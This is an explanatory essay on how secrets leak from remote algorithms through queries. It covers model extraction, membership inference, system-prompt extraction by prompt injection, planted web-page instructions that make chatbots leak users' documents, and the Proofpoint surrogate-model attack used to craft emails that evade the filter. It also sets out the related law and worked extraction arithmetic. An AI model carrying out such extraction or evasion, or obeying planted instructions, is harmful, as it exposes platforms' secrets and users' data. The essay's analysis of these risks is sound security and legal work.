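# Information leakage from remote algorithms as a security issue for online platforms

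## What is a remote algorithm, and what can leak from it?

A remote algorithm is one that a platform runs on its own machines and that outsiders can use but not inspect. Search engines, social media feeds, spam filters, credit scorers and chatbots all take input from a user and return an answer without showing the code that produced it. Each answer depends on that code and so carries some information about it. Someone who collects enough answers may work out a rule the platform wanted to keep private, build a copy of the algorithm, or learn something about a person whose data the platform holds.

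An observer here is anyone outside the platform who tries to learn about the algorithm, whatever the motive. Leakage is the reduction in an observer's uncertainty about a secret from observing the service. A service can therefore leak a secret without stating it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) gave eight language models a secret number and asked for it outright, using four different numbers and five increasingly aggressive prompts. The models refused all 160 requests, but decoders, which estimate the secret from a model's other output, still recovered some information about it.

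### The black-box setting

*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) uses A to denote the algorithm. In each query, the observer chooses an input x, sends it to the platform, and records the answer, A(x). After n queries, the observer has only n pairs of inputs and answers, because outsiders can access only the public side of the service, as regular users do. The query budget is the number of queries the observer has the resources to make or the platform allows.

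Security researchers call this black-box access. The opposite is white-box access, where somebody knows the system's training data, design and internal settings, and many cases fall in between. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind because they need only the interfaces the platform already offers for normal use.

A single input-output pair can be enough to disprove an operator's claim about its algorithm. Le Merrer and colleagues imagine a flight-search site whose operator says it ranks flights by price. If one answer lists a more expensive flight above a cheaper one, the observer knows the claim is false without seeing any code. If the operator promised only "relevance", the observer would need to check many rankings against price, duration, layovers and airline to guess what determines the order.

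Many remote algorithms have a model at their core. A model is a mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the examples. The platform then deploys the model to answer queries.

A feed ranker is a familiar example. Here x is a user's request for a feed, together with what the platform already knows about that user, and A(x) is an ordered list of posts. Outsiders can normally see only the list. In August 2026, however, the social network X published much of its ranking code, including the weights on different signals, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. A walk-through of that code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, explains the main step.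 For each candidate post, a model predicts about sixty things the user might do, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The ranker multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

A post's score is the sum of the probabilities that the user will take various actions, each multiplied by a weight: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, and −234 for a report. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 2% chance of replying to it, those actions add 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 to its score. A 0.1% chance that the user reports it subtracts 0.234, which makes the total negative. After several adjustments, the user sees about 35 posts in order, but not their scores.

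A spam filter returns much less, in effect only a yes or no for each message. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* traced the stages of X's filter for coordinated reply spam through the published code. A language model proposes suspect replies, and fixed checks confirm or discard them. A confirmed detection sets the reply's ranking score to zero and attaches a label that limits its visibility. The filter skips threads whose first author has fewer than 1,000 followers. Without the code, an outsider would notice only that some replies are hard to find.

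The third case is a language-model API. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, so a company can build a language model into its product without holding a copy of the model. Both the input and the answer are text, so each answer carries far more information than a spam filter's yes or no. Some APIs also return the probabilities the model gave to the words it chose, and NIST counts this level of detail in the output as part of query access. Here the algorithm A includes the application as well as the model. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes how an application assembles the model's input from the user's message, the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and the output of software tools. The answer can therefore depend on text that the user did not write and cannot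 see.

### Three kinds of secret

NIST sorts leaks from AI systems by target, which can be the model or its training data. For generative systems, it adds data from users' interactions. The same categories apply to remote algorithms in general. An observer may want to learn about the algorithm itself, the data behind it, or the activity of other people who use it.

The algorithm itself includes the parameters of a model, the thresholds in a filter and the rules of a ranker. Platforms differ widely in which of these they keep secret. X published its ranking weights but withheld the instructions for its reply-spam classifier. According to a comment in the code, this was to reduce "gameability". Onyx Digital Intelligence found that X also released only a small demonstration version of its ranking model, and that the production model is larger. That omission matters because much of a modern ranker's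 behaviour comes from its parameters. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research observed that earlier releases openly showed preferences for Elon Musk's posts, whereas a trained model now controls the selection. Someone who reads the new code learns how the parts fit together but little about which posts will rank highly.

Language models can also leak hidden instructions. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's message to set the model's role, safety policies, answer format and use of tools. It may contain proprietary logic or details that bear on security. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 14,904 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions; 92.2% of them were vulnerable to extraction of those instructions. A leaked prompt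 may be of little value to an observer, depending on what the developer put in it. If a provider hides a model's reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes while working on a task before its final answer, that trace can leak too.

An algorithm's training data can leak even if no outsider receives a copy. With membership inference, an observer works out whether a given record was in that data. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where learning that a person took part reveals their diagnosis. An observer may instead try to learn a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of records with some sensitive attribute, or recover the text of the records. Encryption during training does not prevent this leakage, because the observer queries the finished model.

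Other users' activity includes what they type, search for, upload and click. A chatbot with access to someone's documents may pass their contents to a third party who has planted instructions in a web page the chatbot reads. Information can also leak through a side channel, such as response time or the size of data packets, rather than through the answer itself. Search logs contain detailed user data that could leak. In an affidavit quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026), Google's head of Search, Elizabeth Reid, listed the user data that a US court had ordered Google to share with qualified competitors. It included each query, its location and time, and how the person interacted with the results, including hovers and clicks.

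These categories overlap. Google uses thirteen months of those logs to build one of its search models, so the same click is both a record of a user's activity and part of the model's source data. One leak can also lead to another. NIST notes that observers often extract a model as a step toward another goal, since knowing its parameters lets them mount stronger attacks that require white-box knowledge.

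### Who the observers are

A competitor wants to match a product without repeating the work that went into it. According to an exhibit that the US Department of Justice published from its monopoly case against Google, the right adjustments to Google's ranking signals are hard to find but would be easy to reverse engineer and copy from data. According to another Department of Justice exhibit, a rival could closely approximate Google's search even without obtaining the signals.

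Spammers and fraudsters want to get past a filter, and partial knowledge of it may be enough. "Fighting spam depends on obscurity," Reid wrote in the affidavit. She gave the example of a spammer who buys or hacks a legitimate website and fills it with junk. With Google's spam scores, the spammer could choose sites that Google already rates as low risk. Reid was arguing against a court order, so Google had good reason to stress the danger, but the mechanism is plausible. A fraudster applying for a loan would similarly want to know the lender's cutoff for approval. A thief of personal data may want the algorithm only as a way to reach the records behind it.

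Researchers query the same services to find out whether they treat people fairly or do what their operators claim. Such an examination is called an audit when it is done by someone who does not operate the algorithm. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. It also argues that this access is practical because the same procedure works on different systems, and keeps working when a developer changes a model's design, as long as the types of input and output stay the same.

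Regulators can sometimes demand more information than an algorithm's answers to queries. In June, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority imposed the *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), under which Google must rank ordinary search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria and be transparent about how it does so. During the consultation, Google (2026) had warned that some third-party proposals could expose its systems to manipulation and make spam harder to fight. A regulator without special access must send queries like everyone else, a case that Le Merrer and colleagues include in their setting.

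It can be hard for a platform to tell these people apart. A researcher who submits two nearly identical loan applications to test for discrimination sends much the same traffic as a fraudster looking for the approval cut-off.

### A secret found in ten questions

Suppose a lender places each applicant's income on a scale from 1 to 1,024 and approves everyone at or above a secret cut-off. An observer who knows nothing about the cut-off has 1,024 possibilities to consider. The observer applies with an income at step 512. An approval would mean that the cut-off is 512 or lower, and a refusal that it is 513 or higher. Either way, half the possibilities are gone. The next application goes to the middle of the remaining range, and so on. If the cut-off happens to be 700, the search runs like this:

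| Query | Income step | Answer | Possible cut-offs | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Refused | 513–1,024 | 512 |
| 2 | 768 | Approved | 513–768 | 256 |
| 3 | 640 | Refused | 641–768 | 128 |
| 4 | 704 | Approved | 641–704 | 64 |
| 5 | 672 | Refused | 673–704 | 32 |
| 6 | 688 | Refused | 689–704 | 16 |
| 7 | 696 | Refused | 697–704 | 8 |
| 8 | 700 | Approved | 697–700 | 4 |
| 9 | 698 | Refused | 699–700 | 2 |
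| 10 | 699 | Refused | 700 | 1 |

Ten yes-or-no answers are always enough to identify the cut-off, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Nine answers can form only 2⁹ = 512 different sequences, so at least two cut-offs would produce the same sequence and the observer could not tell them apart. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty removed by the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The observer starts with ten bits of uncertainty, and each answer removes one.

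The search is this quick because the possibilities lie in order, so one refusal rules out every lower cut-off at once. Without that order, the search takes many more tries. For example, a filter might block one phrase out of 1,024 unrelated ones. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) includes a proof that covers this case. To be certain that the filter blocks none of the phrases, an observer must try all 1,024, since any phrase left untried could be the blocked one. If the filter does block one phrase, ten random tries have just under a 1% chance of hitting it.

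The lender would leak more if its refusal letter stated how far the applicant fell short, because one refused application would then reveal the cut-off. The example also assumes that the lender applies the same cut-off to everyone and doesn't change it during the search. *Algorithmic audits of AIs* (Le Merrer, 2024) lists a model that stays stable between queries among the usual assumptions of auditing research, but live services often violate this assumption. Real lenders also weigh many factors, and copying a model with many parameters takes far more than ten queries.

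The observer in the example inferred the lender's cut-off from ten applications, each of which a customer might have sent, without stealing a password or accessing the lender's files. That one number goes out of date as soon as the lender changes it. An intruder who breaks into the lender's servers can copy the cut-off directly, along with the code and the records of every past applicant. NIST also treats the two separately, leaving attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

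The same secret can leak through a break-in or through inference from a system's answers. Google's affidavit discusses at length the possibility that competitors would receive its spam scores under the court order and then lose them to hackers. Spammers would then not need to infer anything from search results. After a break-in, a company can fix the flaw that let the intruder in and change the passwords. The lender has no such flaw to fix, because its system gave ten correct answers to ten valid applications, and the leak alone does not settle whether this was a security breach.

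## When does extracting information count as a security breach?

The lender lost a secret even though nobody broke into its servers. That was a breach if security means keeping secrets, but not if it means only keeping intruders out.

### The case for calling it a breach

Security engineers divide their subject into three properties: confidentiality (only authorised people learn the system's secrets), integrity (nobody tampers with its data or behaviour) and availability (it works when people need it). By this definition, confidentiality depends on who knows the secret, not how they learned it. If a rival learns the lender's cut-off against the lender's wishes, it is no longer confidential, whether the rival copied a file or inferred it from ten applications.

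*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes eleven types of attack on AI systems and links them to the properties they damage. An outsider can carry out several of them with queries alone, including model extraction, membership inference and evasion, in which an attacker writes an input that the model will misjudge. In the guide's comparison with NIST's categories, NIST's single category for model extraction covers two very different attacks, one that works from a model's answers and another, Rowhammer, that disturbs the memory chips of the machine running the model. The guide defines AI security as protection against malicious actions, which leaves out an observer who means no harm.

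Extraction can also cause the same harms as a break-in. Compulife Software, which sells software for comparing life-insurance prices, lost business to competitors who copied its data. Compulife let the public request free quotes on a website, and the competitors used a program to request quotes in bulk and showed them on their own sites. According to the appeals court opinion that Rutstein (2024) appended to his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, fewer people then sought free trials, fewer trials turned into four-month subscriptions, and fewer of those became annual ones.

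To get past a filter, a spammer compares messages that got through with messages that did not, works out which features got messages blocked, and leaves those features out of the next batch. The filter's customers then receive messages it would otherwise have stopped.

If the secret is about a person, a leak harms that person, who may never have used the service. An employer who uses membership inference on a hospital's model could learn that a job applicant had been a patient there, and quietly turn the applicant down. Unlike the lender, which can change its cut-off after a leak, the applicant can't change their medical history.

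The platform may then face legal claims itself. Data-protection law could make the hospital responsible for exposing its patients' data, even though the employer extracted it. A platform may also hold other companies' secrets. Compulife often receives insurance rates before insurers publish them, and a company that had promised to keep such rates confidential could be liable if outsiders inferred them from its answers. A platform that ignores extraction also risks losing trade-secret protection, because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

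### The case against

In everyday speech, a breach means getting past a barrier. Binyomin Rutstein, one of the competitors Compulife sued, made this argument to the US Supreme Court. His lawyers wrote that Compulife's website did not limit how many quotes a visitor could request or ask anyone to accept terms. They contrasted the case with *Physicians Interactive v. Lathian*, a 2003 Virginia case about a program that took a list of doctors from a server, where the public needed a password and a personal identification number to see the list. In 2010 the same Virginia court, in *Cvent v. Eventbrite*, declined to treat copying event-venue listings as hacking, because anyone could read them without logging in.

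The queries also look like ordinary use. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), a federal court in Washington, D.C. compared automated recording of public web pages to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. On this view, if a person may send one query and write down the answer, sending thousands is not an intrusion. The argument is stronger for remote algorithms because every answer leaks some information. If leakage alone were a breach, every reply the lender sent to an honest customer would be one.

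An observer may still have broken the platform's terms of service, but that alone does not make the extraction a security breach. If it did, a platform could turn any unwelcome user into an intruder by changing its terms.

These arguments show that sending a query cannot in itself be the breach, but they are weaker as proof that no breach occurred. A login page is only one sign that a company wants to keep something secret. Compulife encrypted its database, licensed its software, and let website visitors see only the quotes they requested. A visitor could reasonably conclude that the quotes were public but the database was not.

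### A working test

A usable test for a security breach has to be based on the information extracted rather than the query. The relevant factors are whether the information was secret, whether the observer was authorised to learn it, and the consequences of its disclosure.

Information is secret if outsiders do not already know it and the operator has tried to keep it from them. X's ranking weights stopped being secret when X published them, but its instructions for detecting reply spam remain secret. An observer may be authorised to send queries without being authorised to learn everything the answers reveal. Compulife allowed any visitor to see a quote, but that did not obviously allow the visitor to rebuild the database behind it. If the information was secret and the observer was not authorised to learn it, confidentiality has failed. The consequences determine how serious the failure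 is and what response it justifies.

Suppose a competitor, a spammer and a journalist each send the same 5,000 test messages to an email provider's filter, and each works out which words the filter penalises. The provider has never published the list or given any of them permission to learn it.

The competitor uses the list to improve a rival filter. Confidentiality has failed and the provider loses part of its lead, but its customers are as safe as before. The provider therefore has little reason to rebuild the filter immediately, and its natural response is to claim damages, if the law allows it.

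When the spammer has the list, the provider's customers soon start receiving messages that the filter would have stopped. The provider has lost the same list, but now it has an urgent security problem and needs to change the filter, whether or not it can identify or sue the spammer.

The journalist finds that the filter penalises the names of trade unions. The provider did not authorise this discovery, but the law may have. *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which governs trade secrets, requires courts to dismiss a claim against someone who acquired a secret to exercise freedom of expression, including media freedom. Courts must also dismiss the claim if the person was revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. If one of these exceptions applies, the journalist had the authority to learn the secret and there is no breach under the test.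 Publishing the whole word list would be harder to defend, because spammers could also use it and the journalist can report the bias without it.

The difficult part of the test is authorisation. A platform that invites queries may never have specified what users are allowed to infer from the answers, so a security team or a judge has to decide from the circumstances whether an inference was authorised.

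### Proofpoint's leaked scores

Proofpoint's Email Protection service filters companies' incoming mail. Its spam engine gave each message several scores and wrote them into the email's headers, technical lines that most readers never see. Customers used the scores to follow the filter's decisions in their own systems. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that outsiders could see the scores too. If someone wrote to an address that did not exist, a customer's mail server might return the message with the scores attached.

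Will Pearce and Nick Landers, then at Silent Break Security, showed at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019 how an outsider could use those scores. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes their published code, Proof Pudding, as a way to steal scored datasets and build a "copy-cat model". PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* summarises the steps, drawing on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

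The researchers collected emails together with their scores. They compared the different scores and chose one that tracked the others and usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They then trained a surrogate, a neural network that predicted this score from the words in an email, regardless of their order. They could test the surrogate on their own machine without sending anything to Proofpoint. With it, they found that words such as "asset" and "tyson" went with good scores and "unsub" with bad ones. Finally, they used what they had learned to write malicious emails, which the real filter scored favourably.

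On 30 March 2020 the leak received a number in the CVE system, the public register that security teams use to identify known vulnerabilities. The entry, NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), describes how someone could build a copy of the model from the scores and use it to write emails that score well. It lists the extraction itself as the vulnerability and does not mention returned mail.

NIST also rates vulnerabilities with CVSS, a standard scoring system that runs from 0 to 10. The change history in *Proofpoint Email Protection Reverse Engineering Vulnerability* (2020) contains two sets of ratings, made about a month apart. Under the CVSS formula, the earlier set gives a score of 9.1 (critical) and the later set gives 3.7 (low).

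| Rating | 2 April 2020 | 5 May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | High |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | Low |
| Loss of integrity | High | None |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 9.1 | 3.7 |

Proofpoint's response was added to the record between those dates, on 24 April. The company pointed out that the engine detects spam, not viruses or malware, and that the copied score was an interim figure that the product did not use directly to block mail. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes. It said most of its customers used a second engine that adjusts to each recipient in real time, so nobody could copy it from one batch of scores. Even so, Proofpoint accepted that the issue affected every version of Email Protection, and its own revised severity score was also 3.7. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still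 gives 3.7 as the current score and also lists a medium score of 4.3 under an older version of CVSS.

Proofpoint had an obvious interest in a low severity score, but its technical points are relevant. A favourable interim score does not guarantee that an email reaches an inbox, and a copy of the filter becomes less useful as the original changes. The final rating of "none" for integrity loss is harder to accept, because a spam filter exists to keep bad mail out and the register still describes the attacker's goal as delivering malicious emails. The severity score reflects a small loss of secrecy but leaves out the evasion that the leaked information makes possible.

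The flaw was also hard to classify in the register. NIST first filed it under improper input validation and in 2021 moved it to "Incorrect Comparison", but neither category describes an outsider learning too much from a system's output.

The case passes all three parts of the test: Proofpoint kept its model secret, outsiders had no authority to learn it, and spam could follow. But it is a limited precedent for the lender, because Proofpoint's customers could change how their mail systems were set up. Proofpoint advised them to reject mail to non-existent addresses before it reached the servers that returned it, and said they could also remove the score headers without making the filter less effective. The lender has no spare output to remove, because its answers are the service.

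### Reverse engineering and trade secrets

A CVE number does not give anyone a right to sue. Trade secret law is the closest legal match for most extraction. It protects commercially valuable information that is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unlike a patent, a trade secret gives its owner no exclusive right to the idea, so someone who discovers it by lawful means may use it.

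Reverse engineering is one of those means. The EU directive permits people to learn a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is available to the public. This wording suits a machine that a buyer can take apart. Users of a remote algorithm never possess it, and the wording leaves open whether querying a service counts as testing a product.

The permission also has limits. According to the directive's opening explanations, reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product is lawful unless a contract provides otherwise, though other laws may restrict such contracts. Unauthorised copying of files that contain the secret is unlawful, as is any other conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices". That last phrase allows courts to treat mass extraction by a competitor differently from extraction by a curious customer. EU lawmakers recognised that easy reverse engineering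 exposes some companies to "parasitic copying", but left that problem to national laws on unfair competition.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue over secrets acquired by "improper means". The term includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage, but excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and any other lawful means of acquisition. Courts can read this exclusion narrowly, as *Compulife v. Newman* shows.

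The competitors in that case sent more than 800,000 automated requests to Compulife's website in four days, or more than two a second. A person making one request a minute around the clock would have needed about eighteen months. The requests covered only two postal areas, one in New York and one in Florida, but each request could return several quotes. The trial court put the total number of quotes at between 3 million and 43.5 million.

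The first trial judge, in 2018, ruled for the competitors because every quote was public. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, disagreed. The judges held that a collection can be secret even if anyone can see a single item from it. They said that gathering quotes by hand would probably be proper, but using a bot to gather "an otherwise infeasible amount of data" might not be. They compared this to a 1970 case in which covert aerial photography of a DuPont plant was ruled improper even though the plant was visible from above.

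Compulife won the second trial, and the appeals court upheld its trade-secret victory on 1 August 2024. The competitors had to pay about $184,000 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages. The court again said that conduct can be improper without breaking any other law, and that an owner can win even after taking no precautions against the particular method used. At least in trade-secret law, this undercuts the argument that a breach requires defeating a barrier.

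The judges accepted that scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, can be "perfectly legitimate", but stressed that these competitors had copied the order of Compulife's code so that the website would accept their requests. Rutstein's lawyers replied that any scraper must use the site's own parameters, which anyone can find in the page's source code. If they are right, copying the order of the code does little to distinguish this case from ordinary scraping, and the main difference is the number of requests. McCarthy had already criticised the 2020 decision in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, describing it as the first from a federal appeals court in more than five years to expand liability for scrapers.

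The Supreme Court declined to hear Rutstein's appeal on 24 February 2025. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025), a law firm bulletin, notes that the court has never taken a case on the meaning of the 2016 Act. The court did not endorse the ruling by declining the appeal, and courts in other parts of the country can still disagree with it.

It is unclear how far *Compulife* applies to model extraction. The competitors in that case collected data stored in a database, whereas an observer who fits a surrogate to an algorithm's answers infers a rule from its behaviour, which is closer to the reverse engineering that Congress exempted. But the court's reasoning about volume applies to both. A person could easily send ten loan applications by hand, but could not collect millions of answers that way to train a rival model, as happened in the distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026.

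### Hidden prompts and false identities

*OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical* could have tested these rules on a language model. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service that answers doctors' medical questions, sued Pathway, a Canadian competitor, in a Massachusetts federal court in February 2025. It accused Pathway of using stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks to take its trade secrets and build a copycat product. Prompt injection means writing input that a language model will treat as an instruction, in this case to reveal how the service worked. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, one of the "crown jewels" OpenEvidence accused Pathway of stealing was its system prompt.

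A hidden prompt is hard to protect as a trade secret because the model processes it every time it answers. Mayer Brown's *Trade Secrets Emerge as Path for Cos. to Protect AI Works* likewise notes that outsiders can extract confidential information by exploiting a system's basic purpose, which is to respond to requests.

OpenEvidence's strongest allegation, however, was that Pathway impersonated a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get around a restriction on non-medical use (Bloomberg Law, *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets*, 2025). Congress lists misrepresentation as an improper means. A court could therefore have ruled for OpenEvidence on the false identity alone, without deciding whether someone who had not lied about their identity may use prompts to extract a chatbot's instructions.

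No court ruled on either point in the Pathway case. OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, after the telehealth company Doximity bought Pathway. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the allegations in a separate suit against Doximity, filed in June 2025. A third suit, against Veracity Health, ended in a settlement announced soon after OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case.

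Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the case against it in September 2025, accusing OpenEvidence of using the courts to stifle competition. Law360's case page, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*, lists no ruling on that request as of its latest report, dated 25 November 2025. Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law* notes that the suit also involves allegations of impersonating authorised users, so even a judgment might not settle whether extracting information without impersonation counts as a breach.

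### Computer misuse and broken terms

OpenEvidence also sued Pathway under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. The law applies much more clearly to stolen credentials than to ordinary queries. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to obtain information do not exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. McCarthy cites two earlier decisions that limited how the law applies to scraping: *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2019), from the federal appeals court for the western states, and *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a later stage of the Washington case in which the court made the tape-recorder comparison.

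More recently, a debt-collection firm sued two former employees who had shared a spreadsheet of passwords. An appeals court found that they had broken workplace policy but not the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that the passwords were not trade secrets. The Supreme Court let that ruling stand on 30 March 2026, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026). If sharing passwords against an employer's rules is not computer fraud, sending ten loan applications from a legitimate account is unlikely to be.

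A platform can still sue for breach of contract if a contract exists. Compulife could not rely on terms of service because its website had none when the competitors collected the quotes. In *Cvent*, the operator had written terms but had not displayed them where a reasonable user would notice them, so the court did not enforce them. A platform has a stronger claim if it requires users to accept clear terms before sending queries. In the EU, such terms may also remove the permission to reverse engineer.

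The same terms bind researchers and journalists. Le Merrer and colleagues, who base their analysis mainly on French law, warn that an outside auditor has probably violated the platform's terms of service. They write that the auditor risks prosecution, whatever the audit finds, unless the law or the platform has granted a right to audit. Tests that use real people's data, such as CVs found online, may also breach privacy law, and a judge may then refuse to consider the results. Auditors can avoid this by inventing their inputs and using the answers to build a surrogate, but Le Merrer and colleagues expect courts to give that evidence less weight. They consider it better suited to whistleblowing than to a trial.

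## How many queries does it take to copy an algorithm?

The judges in *Compulife* distinguished requests that a person could make by hand from requests that only a program could make. A person could copy a simple scoring formula by hand with a few dozen queries, but a 2026 attack on part of a small image classifier that returned only labels used about two billion, which only a program could send. The number of queries needed depends mostly on the size of the algorithm and how much each answer reveals.

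### The counting bound

An observer who knows that an algorithm is one of M candidates needs at least log₂M yes-or-no queries to be sure of identifying it, because n answers can form only 2ⁿ different sequences.

Finding the lender's cut-off among 1,024 possibilities takes ten queries, which meets this bound exactly because log₂ 1,024 = 10. Suppose instead that the lender rates applicants on ten separate factors, each on the same scale, and approves only those who reach a secret cut-off on every factor. There are 1,024¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of cut-offs, or about 10³⁰, but the bound is only 100 queries. An observer can achieve it by starting with an applicant at the top step on every factor, who always passes, and searching for one cut-off at a time while keeping the other factors at the top. Each extra factor multiplies the number of candidates by 1,024 but adds only ten queries.

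The bound is a minimum, and some algorithms take far more queries to copy. For the filter that blocks one of 1,024 unrelated phrases, the bound is again ten, but an observer may need as many as 1,023.

More detailed answers lower the minimum number of queries. An answer with 1,024 possible values can carry as much information as ten yes-or-no answers, so the minimum for the ten cut-offs would fall from 100 queries to ten.

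### Solving for the weights

Many scoring systems use a linear formula, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

With d features, the formula has d + 1 unknowns: the d weights and the constant b. Each numerical answer gives the observer one equation, so d + 1 answers fix every unknown. Suppose the secret weights are 2, −1 and 0.5 and the constant is 3. The observer sends four inputs:

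| Input | Answer | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | The constant is 3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 5 | The first weight is 5 − 3 = 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | The second weight is 2 − 3 = −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 3.5 | The third weight is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 |

The observer now has the whole formula. For a new input such as (4, 2, 6), the copy gives 8 − 2 + 3 + 3 = 12, as the original would. Three answers would not have been enough, because infinitely many formulas would fit them. Four other inputs would also work, as long as the observer could not work out the answer to any one of them from the answers to the other three.

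X's ranker also adds up weighted numbers, in this case about sixty predicted probabilities. Outsiders could work out all the weights with about sixty queries if they could choose the probabilities and see the resulting scores, but they can do neither.

Rounding makes the weights harder to calculate, but not impossible. If the service rounded its answers to whole numbers, the last answer in the table would be 3 or 4, and the observer would calculate the third weight as 0 or 1. The observer could instead send (0, 0, 100), which returns 53, and calculate (53 − 3) / 100 = 0.5. This works only if the service accepts such a large input.

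Many services report a probability instead of a raw score. Logistic regression, one of the most common methods, converts the linear score s into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The observer can reverse this step with s = ln(p / (1 − p)) and then solve the same equations. In the example, the service would return 0.9526, 0.9933, 0.8808 and 0.9707, which convert back to 3, 5, 2 and 3.5, apart from small rounding errors. Precision matters more here because the curve is nearly flat when p is close to 1. If the service gave only two decimal places, 0.95 and 0.99 would convert to 2.944 and 4.595, and the first weight would come out as 1.65 instead of 2.

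### Commercial prediction services in 2016

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that this algebra worked on real online services, which trained a model on a customer's data and then answered queries about new cases. Google and BigML also let customers charge other people for those answers. Almost all the services returned a precise probability or confidence value with each prediction.

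The researchers first trained logistic models on public datasets and extracted them with d + 1 queries each, an average of 41 and a maximum of 113. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, each copy would have cost less than ten cents. The researchers then extracted models they had set up in their own accounts on the live services of Amazon and BigML, and these copies also matched the originals on every input tested.

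| Service | Model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, personal income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The first figure equals the number of unknowns in the digits model. The model had 64 features and a separate linear formula for each of the ten digits, which makes 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns, and the researchers sent one query for each. The income model took longer because Amazon sorted numerical features into ranges before applying the formula, so the researchers first had to find the edges of those ranges.

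A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, rather than a formula, until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, and returns the answer stored there. BigML's confidence values often differed from leaf to leaf, so an observer could use them to tell leaves apart. The researchers changed one feature at a time and noted when the confidence value changed, which revealed the tests leading to each leaf. For example, if an item of size 50 stays in the same leaf until its size falls to 40 or rises above 60, the tree has thresholds at 40 and 60.

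The number of queries needed to copy a model did not depend on how much data its owner had used to train it. A logistic model with 40 features took 41 queries, whether it had been trained on a thousand records or a billion. Anyone who wanted more than 41 predictions would have saved money by copying the model first.

### When the service returns only a label

An observer who receives only a label instead of a numerical answer can still get an equation by searching for inputs at which the label flips, because the score there is zero.

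If the service uses the same formula and approves any input with a score above zero, it approves (0, 0, 0). When the observer lowers the first feature and leaves the others at zero, the answer changes to a refusal at −1.5. Raising only the second feature changes the answer at 3, and lowering only the third changes it at −6. At each of these points, the feature's contribution cancels out the constant b, so the three weights must be b/1.5, −b/3 and b/6. The observer can't learn b from the labels, because doubling every number in the formula would leave them all unchanged, but any positive value of b gives a formula that reproduces every label.

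The extra queries are needed to find the points where the output flips. If each feature can range from −10 to 10, a binary search of twenty queries locates one of these points to within about 0.00001. Three searches take about 60 queries, compared with four when the service returned scores.

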